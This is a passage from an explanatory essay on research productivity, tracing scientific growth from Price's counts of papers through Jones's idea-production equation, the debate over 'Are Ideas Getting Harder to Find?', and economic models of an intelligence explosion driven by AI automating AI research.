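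Kurzweil answers such evidence by arguing that official statistics miss most of the progress. A computer that costs the same as last year's and does twice as much may barely register, and a free service may not register at all. Statisticians do adjust prices for quality, though probably not by enough. But the understatement would have to keep growing to reconcile the figures with his law. If the statistics understate growth by one percentage point every year, true growth is one point higher and just as steady.

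## 1963 to 2024: Counting papers, patents and researchers

### Price's curve

Counting scientific papers avoids one weakness of Kurzweil's milestones, since nobody has to judge which discoveries matter. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, made the method famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted the scientific journals founded since 1665 and found about 100 by the start of the nineteenth century, 1,000 by the middle and 10,000 by 1900. A tenfold rise every fifty years means a doubling every fifteen. The numbers of papers and scientists had grown at a similar pace.

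Price also pointed out that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. This follows from the doubling time. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a scientist lives for 45 years after starting work, seven eighths of all scientists to date started within the last 45 years and are still alive. Someone could have made the same remark in 1700 or 1850, so it does not show that Price was writing at a special moment.

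He didn't think the growth could last. Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", so he expected the exponential to turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve. He also thought the number of good scientists grew only as the square root of the total, so a country would have to quadruple the whole profession to double the number of good ones.

The growth of the scientific literature has not levelled off yet. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz combined four large publication databases and estimated long-run growth of 4.1 per cent a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes 115 years. If the number of scientists grows as fast as the number of papers, Price's absurd result would arrive in the late 2070s, so the levelling-off he forecast could still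 come, though later than he expected.

A rising count of papers shows that science produces more, but not that the same effort achieves more. If the numbers of papers and authors both double every 17 years while the technology they study improves by a constant percentage each year, every measure of output grows exponentially, but research productivity halves every 17 years.

Papers are also an unreliable unit. Researchers can split one result into three papers, and employers who reward publication give them a reason to do so. The surge of papers in 2025 and 2026 has made the counts even harder to interpret. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević tried to measure the range of topics separately from the number of papers. She divided 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into batches of equal size and counted the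 different terms in each batch's titles. The range of topics did not reliably grow in the same periods as the number of papers.

### Jones's equation

Paul Romer proposed a theory linking researchers to progress in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). In Romer's theory, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

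Romer chose this form partly for convenience, and wrote that recent history gave no evidence of shrinking opportunities for research. The economist Charles Jones found such evidence in the numbers of scientists. In a 1995 passage quoted in the essayist Crawford's *Draft for comment*, Jones noted that the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. Romer's theory implied that growth should have become about five times as fast, but it had not sped up nearly that much.

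In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones proposed a more general equation:

progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Progress is how much technology improves in a year. A is the current level of technology, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the general pace.

The exponent λ describes the stepping-on-toes effect. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ = 1, but less than that if λ is lower, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Price's rule that the number of good scientists grows as the square root of the total would correspond to λ = 0.5 if only the good ones contributed.

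The exponent β (beta) describes the fishing-out effect, the degree to which later ideas are harder to find. Its meaning is clearest after dividing both sides by A, which turns progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Romer's theory is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances, unless the number of researchers increases.

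Past knowledge can still help produce new knowledge when β is positive. If β = 0.5, doubling A raises the absolute progress that a fixed group of researchers makes each year by 41 per cent, but that progress would have to double to keep the growth rate steady. Research productivity, which is a percentage measure, can therefore fall even as knowledge makes researchers more effective. Past discoveries reduce absolute progress only when β is above 1.

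For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so that

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers

The returns ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1.5, for example, the ratio is one half, so technology doubles each time the number of researchers quadruples. If the number of researchers stops rising, progress continues but slows. The equation then has the same form as Ord's growth equation with p = 1 − β, and each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the last.

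Steady exponential growth therefore requires exponentially more researchers. In the long run this depends on a growing population, since the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 per cent. Romer said in a 2018 interview that his 1990 model had predicted much too fast an acceleration, and that Jones was right about diminishing returns (quoted in Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*).

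### Measuring research productivity

Jones's evidence covered the whole economy, and some economists thought the total could be misleading. A larger economy might spread its researchers over more products, so that the number working on each product, and the productivity of their research, stays the same. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) tested this by looking at individual products, diseases and firms.

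"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as an effective number of researchers, which is total spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $100,000, a firm that spends $30 million has 300 effective researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment. Dividing by earnings also roughly adjusts for differences in talent, because a firm that hires less able people can usually pay them less.

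Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this as constant growth of 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Samsung and more than two dozen other firms. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period.

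Research effort rose 18-fold in the 43 years after 1971 while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is 4.17 halvings, or one every 10.3 years. The industry therefore had to double its research effort about once a decade to maintain the rate of improvement.

The size of the measured decline in research productivity depends on which research is counted. The share of Intel's patents that were in semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010, so much of its later research may have been unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, they found an 8-fold decline. A broader measure gave a 26-fold decline. Counting only Intel's research gave a 347-fold decline, but that mostly reflects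 the company's growth, since Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

The table gives results for selected cases. The values of β assume λ = 1. The medical cases have no β value because Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in absolute amounts.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
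| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | – | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
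| Firms, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues compared growth in crop yields per acre with public and private spending on plant breeding and crop protection. Yields of the four crops they studied roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Cotton is the only case in the table in which research productivity rose. But when only breeding research is counted, productivity fell by 3.4 per cent a year for cotton and 9.9 per cent a year for corn.

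In medicine, they calculated how many years of life falling death rates had saved, and divided by the number of publications or clinical trials on the disease. In the mid-1980s, for each cancer trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that drug research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving it down 5-fold by 2014.

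The firm data cover companies listed on American stock markets. Among the 469 firms with figures for three decades, research productivity fell on average by a factor of 9.2, though it rose at 12 per cent of them. This is the weakest of the tests, because sales can grow for many reasons other than new ideas, and a successful young company usually grows more slowly as it gets bigger, regardless of the supply of ideas.

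For the US economy, the measure of progress is total factor productivity, which Philippon also studied. From the 1930s to the 2000s, its growth rate was fairly stable, slowing by a factor of less than two, while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. American firms also use foreign research, but the decline is about as large or larger when researchers in other rich countries are counted.

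Research productivity fell quickly for chips, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table. This is because β measures the decline per unit of progress, and chips made far more progress than anything else. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, a returns ratio of roughly 5. The ratio for the whole economy is only about 0.3, although "ideas are getting harder to find" describes both cases.

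The choice of wage makes little difference to this contrast. When Bloom and colleagues divided spending by national income per person instead of graduate earnings, β for the economy fell from 3.4 to 2.6, and β for chips stayed at 0.2. When they set λ to 0.75 instead of 1, the halving time rose from 10 years to 14 for chips and from 13 to 17 for the economy.

Economists have proposed several reasons for the decline. Samuel Kortum modelled research as a random search in which a new design is useful only if it beats the best one so far. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of possibilities, the hundredth attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record, and the ten-thousandth has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Improvements therefore become harder to find even though the range of possible designs has not shrunk. Benjamin Jones emphasised the burden of knowledge, the idea that each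 generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Consistent with this, he found that inventors were getting older before their first patent and working in larger teams. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may also be doing more research merely to defend their markets, and that governments may have cut basic research.

### What counts as one idea

Guzey and colleagues object that these results depend on an arbitrary unit. Bloom and colleagues assume that one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If one idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the number of ideas per year would have risen more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues divide that by the 18-fold rise in effort and get a 64,000-fold increase in research productivity from the same data.

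Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the unit between cases. Life expectancy and crop yields had both been rising in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues counted absolute gains for life expectancy and percentage gains for crops. Guzey and colleagues add that US total factor productivity has grown linearly since at least 1950, which agrees with Philippon's finding of additive growth.

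In *Should-Read*, a short note, the economist DeLong (2017) asked of proportional growth, "why should that be the benchmark?" Crawford gives an example of how odd the benchmark can look. A company's sales double in a year when it has five salespeople, who each sell $1 million. The next year it has ten salespeople, each still sells $1 million, and total sales double again. Everyone is as good at the job as before, but productivity measured as percentage growth divided by staff has halved.

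Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit, and wrote in 2017 that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In a reply printed with the critique, they argue that linear growth strengthens their case, because if exponentially rising effort produces only linear progress, exponential progress must be harder still.

The reply is correct about exponential growth, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit of an idea doesn't matter for that narrower question. That question is also the one that bears on an intelligence explosion, since exponential and super-exponential growth are both defined by percentage growth rates. Given the objection, though, the chip result doesn't show that a researcher in 2014 contributed less than one in 1971, or that engineers were running out of ideas in the everyday sense.

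The second objection is that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. The measure fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues also complain, as Kurzweil does, that official statistics miss free services.

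These examples are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 41 and any result for a single decade, but they cast less doubt on the direction of the trend. If research productivity had stayed constant since 1930, a 23-fold rise in effort would have made growth 23 times faster. Crawford quotes a similar calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander, who starts from growth of 2 per cent in 1930 and gets about 50 per cent a year today. At that rate the economy would double about every two years. National statistics probably miss a good deal of innovation, but they would not miss growth that fast.

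Guzey and colleagues also try to overturn the chip result. They start with the 8-fold rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues got from patent shares. They halve it, assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes, such as solar cells and sensors. They divide the result by four because the most gifted engineers may have moved to software, then halve it again because old firms may be slow and bureaucratic. Effort then appears to have fallen by half.

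They present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find constant research productivity in chips implausible. The adjustment for other uses of semiconductors is a fair correction to the measure of effort. The adjustment for talent partly repeats what dividing by wages already does, though wages may not track talent closely. The adjustment for bureaucracy is harder to justify, because if bureaucracy makes researchers less productive, then research productivity has fallen and bureaucracy is the reason. The cause matters for forecasts, since an organisation could remove bureaucracy but not a shortage of good ideas.

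### Progress with harder ideas

Crawford thinks people often misread Bloom and colleagues as explaining why growth has slowed, or as showing that it must. In Jones's equation, progress depends both on how hard ideas are to find and on how much effort goes into finding them. Moore's law continued for decades despite falling research productivity because spending rose fast enough to compensate.

Crawford adds that progress sped up over thousands of years, whereas if ideas only ever got harder to find, it should have been fastest in prehistory, when the easiest discoveries were still to be made. Something must have more than offset the growing difficulty, and he points to better research tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, as well as the number of researchers. A slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century also needs a cause that changed at about that time, and he suspects the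 institutions that fund, regulate and carry out research.

Crawford's argument depends on research effort continuing to rise. The number of human researchers can't grow exponentially forever unless the population does too, and he accepts this as a long-term concern. He also warns that measured research productivity is a residual, what is left after dividing growth by effort. An invention raises total factor productivity only once firms adopt it, so delays in approval or marketing would show up as falling research productivity even if laboratories worked as well as ever.

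Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this by examining separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched US patents to confidential census records for 1977 to 2021, which cover American private-sector firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies had relied on, but it rose even for those firms when Fort and colleagues counted citations from other firms or breakthrough patents instead of all patents.

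Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research tended to get about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s, and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. Firms with faster-growing stocks of patents also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the part of that growth not explained by a firm's patents, staff, size and age declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas than they used to.

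This is serious evidence that the problem is partly outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence against a fishing-out effect, because patents per dollar measure absolute output. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, absolute progress per researcher is δ × A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. We would therefore expect patents per dollar to rise if β were similar to its value for chips, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas firms don't patent may have become harder to find.

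They also criticize how economists use β. Anyone who fits a separate value to each industry and period can match any history perfectly. But β is a constant in Jones's equation, and if its value has to change from case to case, it gives little guidance about those nobody has measured.

### Disruptive papers and missing references

Citations are another way to judge research, and they don't require measuring growth or spending. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They checked whether later work that cited a paper also cited that paper's predecessors.

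Their measure, the CD index, scores every later paper that cites either the original paper or something in the original's reference list. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original and none of its references, −1 if it cites the original and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores over the five years after the original's publication. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to +1, and one that builds on them and is cited alongside them scores close to −1.

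Average disruptiveness scores fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. Patent scores followed a similar course from 1980. As the averages fell, the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, while the number of other papers increased greatly. If an ever larger research effort produced a constant number of major advances, that would be another case of growing output with falling productivity.

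In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues challenged the finding that science has become less disruptive. Later papers can't cite the references of a paper that has none, so any such paper scores exactly +1 for disruptiveness if it is cited. Databases list many old papers as having no references, but when Holst and colleagues checked the originals, they found that most had references the databases had failed to record. They also found that a plotting error had left these papers out of a chart of the scores, although the averages included them.

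A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose papers with recorded references always average 0.02, papers with none score 1, and the share with none falls from 40 per cent to 2 per cent as databases improve. The overall average then drops from 0.41 to 0.04, about the size of the declines that Park and colleagues reported, even though no scientist has changed what they write or cite. Holst and colleagues also found the decline in simulations where citations were random.

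Park's group replied in 2025 that the decline remains after removing papers without references. They said that a regression by Holst and colleagues, designed to correct for such papers, also shows a statistically significant fall. They added that the database their critics used has nearly three times as many papers without references as their own database. But with tens of millions of papers, almost any trend is statistically significant, even a small one. The dispute is now more about how much of the original drop was real than about whether scores fell at all.

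Other researchers found different biases. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both the original and one of its references. For patents, Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder pointed out that Park and colleagues' data omit citations to patents from before 1976, so early patents seem to have fewer predecessors than they had. Restoring those citations made the decline much smaller.

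The original curves are thus weak evidence that science has become over 90 per cent less disruptive. Even a confirmed decline would be a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a field can advance quickly by improving one method for decades, as chipmaking did under Moore's law. The estimates of research productivity don't depend on citations, so Park's result barely affects the strength of the case for a fishing-out effect.

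### When the researchers improve as well

Throughout this history, the supply of researchers grew mainly for reasons outside the equation, such as larger populations, more universities and bigger budgets. Better chips led to more spending on chip research, but they did not directly produce more chip engineers. If progress itself increases the supply of researchers, as it does in Kremer's model by raising population, the same β leads to a different result.

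The simplest version assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the technology they work on. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β (a returns ratio above 1) and slows if λ is less than β. In the growth equation, p = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and the β for chips, each doubling of the technology would make the growth rate 1.74 times as high. With the β for the US economy, each doubling would cut the growth rate to about a fifth. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on how much research productivity fell relative to the progress made.

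The chip calculation should not be taken as a forecast, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Chip designers have relied on computers for decades, and those computers improved enormously between 1971 and 2014. Measured research productivity already includes the computers' help, and it still fell 18-fold. That help was not enough to make chip progress self-sustaining. A machine that replaced the engineers might be enough, but there is no historical example of one.

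λ and β are also harder to estimate from past data than their ratio. When effort and technology both grow steadily, λ = 1 with β = 0.2 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. But if the research force suddenly became a hundred times larger, progress would at first be a hundred times faster in the first case and ten times faster in the second. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when effort doubles within a year than when it doubles over a decade, so values estimated from slow historical growth may overstate how much a sudden expansion would speed up progress.

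The reasons for the decline could matter as much as its size. If the burden of knowledge explains most of it, the obstacle is the decades each human has to spend learning, and researchers who could copy what others know would largely avoid it. If Kortum's random search explains most of it, any researcher making the same kind of attempt would face the same poor odds of beating the current best design, and only more attempts or better-chosen ones would help. Physical experiments, such as growing a crop for a season or following patients for five years, would still take as long.

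## 2017 to 2025: Economic models in which AI does the research

Better AI software could increase the number of researchers working to improve it, which better chips never did for chip design. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, and halving the computing each copy needs doubles the number of copies. Since 2017, economists and forecasters have modelled what would follow, and their results depend heavily on λ and β, the two exponents in Jones's equation.

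### Putting AI into Jones's equation

Suppose AI does all the research at a company. The supply of research labour then depends on how much computing power (compute, for short) the company uses to run AI researchers, and on how much research it gets from each unit of compute:

research labour = compute × A

Here A is the level of the company's AI software. Most studies measure it by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a company needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Putting this labour into Jones's equation gives

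progress = (δ × compute^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company adds no chips, everything in the bracket is constant, so progress accelerates under the usual condition that the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder, but it also adds enough labour to do research 2^λ times as fast.

The assumption that labour rises in proportion to A is easiest to defend if A measures the cost of running a model. But existing estimates for AI measure the cost of training one, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Cheaper training lets a company build a more capable model on the same chips, which is different from running more copies of the old model. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to such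 gains.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single number. If it were one, a large enough group of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection could help either side of the debate. If numbers can't replace talent, a million copies of a mediocre model would achieve less than the equation implies, but an improvement in ability would achieve more.

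Papers also state the threshold in different ways. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use r for the ratio λ/β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead ask whether a sum equal to the power of A, 1 + λ − β, exceeds 1. Both numbers are 1 at the threshold but usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and the power is 1.3.

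### Three cases with fixed compute

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ = 0.6, that the company adds no chips, and that the first doubling takes four months.

| | β = 0.75 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 5th doubling (months) | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
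| 10th doubling (months) | 10.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| First ten doublings (months) | 67 | 30 | 19 |
| All doublings (months) | no limit | 60 | 21 |

With β = 0.75, progress slows but never stops, and a thousandfold improvement takes five and a half years. With β = 0.3, the tenth doubling takes less than three weeks, and the formula's value becomes infinite after 21 months.

The case with β = 0.5 is past the threshold, but it would look ordinary for a long time. A company would make 3.2 doublings in the first year, compared with three if each doubling still took four months. The pace doesn't double until A has improved a thousandfold, which takes 30 months instead of the 40 it would take at a constant pace.

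The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, so the ratio alone doesn't determine it. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is again 1.2, but the formula reaches infinity after 117 months instead of 60.

Change can also be fast when the ratio is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, a ratio of about 0.3. At that ratio, technology could not sustain its own acceleration. But if AI makes the effective number of researchers grow fivefold every year for a decade, the same equation gives a 50-fold improvement in technology, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. All the acceleration comes from growth in the number of researchers, as it did in the twentieth century, when that number grew much more slowly.

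Replacing people with AI could also cause a large jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about half a million tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as present models.

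If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 equally able people, progress would at first be about 250 times faster with λ = 0.6, but only 16 times faster with λ = 0.3. A shortage of compute for experiments could make the speedup much smaller.

### Tasks that resist automation

These calculations assume that AI does every part of the research. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production and research as sets of tasks that machines take over one by one. If every task is necessary, the tasks left to people limit progress however fast the machines become, which is an example of Baumol's cost disease.

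Tadepalli applied their model to AI research and derived a ceiling on how much research a company can do, even with unlimited AI labour:

maximum research = human researchers × (share of tasks left to humans)^(−1/(1−σ))

The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any of the work missing from another.

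| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks because all the human researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. But its height is very sensitive to σ, and nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole.

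Aghion and his co-authors stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli shows that it can be enough for the share of tasks left to humans to keep shrinking fast enough, which is a weaker condition. If σ = 0.5 and this share halves with every doubling of A, the ceiling on research quadruples each time. With λ = 0.6, this rising ceiling would allow progress to accelerate for any β below 1.2.

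If the human share instead halves only once in every ten doublings of A, the ceiling rises by 15 per cent per doubling. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, growth would eventually slow by about 12 per cent per doubling, even though the returns ratio is 2. Tadepalli's version of the loop needs both more automation and better efficiency, because automating more tasks without improving efficiency only spreads the same AI workforce over more work.

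Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied past automation in key sectors of the US economy. In their preliminary figures, the productivity of capital on individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They conclude that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The benefit therefore builds up over time, and the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit the resulting growth.

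The forecaster Tom Davidson included partial automation in a 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In the model, companies can also buy more chips, and AI can improve the chips. This is more realistic than a model in which AI suddenly replaces human researchers and hardware stays fixed, but it requires assumptions about spending, hardware and the order in which AI takes over tasks. His later work with Daniel Eth and others mostly returned to the narrower question of what happens after AI has automated all the research.

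### Estimating the ratio

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that AI could plausibly cause a software intelligence explosion, one driven entirely by better software on a fixed stock of chips. They relied largely on estimates of λ/β between 1 and 4. They drew heavily on work by Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who had compared several ways of estimating the ratio.

The simplest method, which Davidson used in 2023, is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works for a rough calculation but can give the wrong answer when λ is small. The other methods fit the whole equation to a series of measurements. Linear regression works when there are enough frequent measurements. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior guess, which helps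 when data are scarce. Since the equation has three unknowns, even noise-free data must include at least four measurements of the technology.

One of Erdil and colleagues' main examples was Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured how much less computation each new version needed to match an older one. Efficiency mostly rose in small steps, but it jumped in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. Such a jump can distort estimates from a method designed for small random fluctuations, so they also used statistical models that allow for jumps. They found that the estimated ratio changed substantially depending on how they modeled the noise.

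The table gives the main estimates that Tadepalli collected. Ho and Whitfill published theirs in 2025.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Ho and Whitfill's range for a third area of AI research was 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates make an accelerating loop plausible, but only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1. The others are also compatible with a loop that slows down.

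Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaging the central estimates for the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times its present rate after about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas the stepping-on-toes effect should keep λ at or below 1. If we hold the ratio fixed and lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, and with λ = 0.6 it takes 37. The 17-month figure is therefore at the fast end of what the estimated ratio implies, though the calculation leaves out any jump when AI researchers first replace people.

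### Why the data are weak

Researchers can't directly observe either side of the ratio. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in a field, but it is unclear where a field ends. Suppose efficiency and the number of specialists both double every nine months. The ratio is then 1, but it rises to 2 if we count a broader group of researchers whose number doubles every 18 months. New fields are especially prone to this problem because a small group of specialists can grow very quickly.

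Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Often no available measure does. The likely reason is that the data are too few and too noisy to show how large the effect of research on software is, since few people would conclude that there is none. If so, the data also can't show whether λ is larger than β.

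Technology is no easier to measure. An algorithm may save a lot of compute on large problems and very little on small ones, or work well on one benchmark and badly on another, so a single number for efficiency has to average over these differences. Researchers can avoid the averaging by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, but the result then depends on which benchmark and level they choose.

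The growth of computing power may have inflated the estimates, because companies were training ever larger AI models throughout the period and some algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains when training uses a lot of compute than when it uses little. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a lower ratio if compute stops growing, as it does in these economic models.

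Other omissions push the estimate down. Most studies leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools, although these have contributed a lot to recent progress. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

It is also uncertain whether the equation holds when progress is fast, because economists have mostly checked it against technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. The equation implies that infinite labour would bring infinite progress immediately, which can't be true if some problems have to be solved in sequence. The ratio also can't stay above 1 forever, since software will eventually approach physical limits.

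### From a threshold to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much acceleration would follow full automation. They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold at once. They assume that the company's stock of chips then stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or check whether it is legal.

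Their version of Jones's equation combines labour with the compute used for experiments. A new exponent, α, gives the relative importance of labour, and the returns ratio becomes λα/β. They set α at 0.5, so 100 times as much labour with the same compute counts as only ten times the research input. Their median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a ratio of 1.2.

They ran many simulations, drawing the parameters at random from these ranges:

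| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up partly on interviews with five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much such a workforce would accelerate overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They converted the average into a tenfold speed-up for software alone. Their equation gives a 15-fold speed-up, and they chose a median of eightfold to be cautious.

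The starting ratio is the result of a chain of judgements that begins with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision:

| Step | Ratio after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
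| Returns fall as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but some have little evidence. For the doubling at the second step, Davidson and Houlden chose a value between about 1.7, based on small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, based on studies of human productivity. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two estimates of how fast image-recognition software became more efficient. One estimate, which held performance fixed, was a doubling time of 16 months, and the other was nine months.

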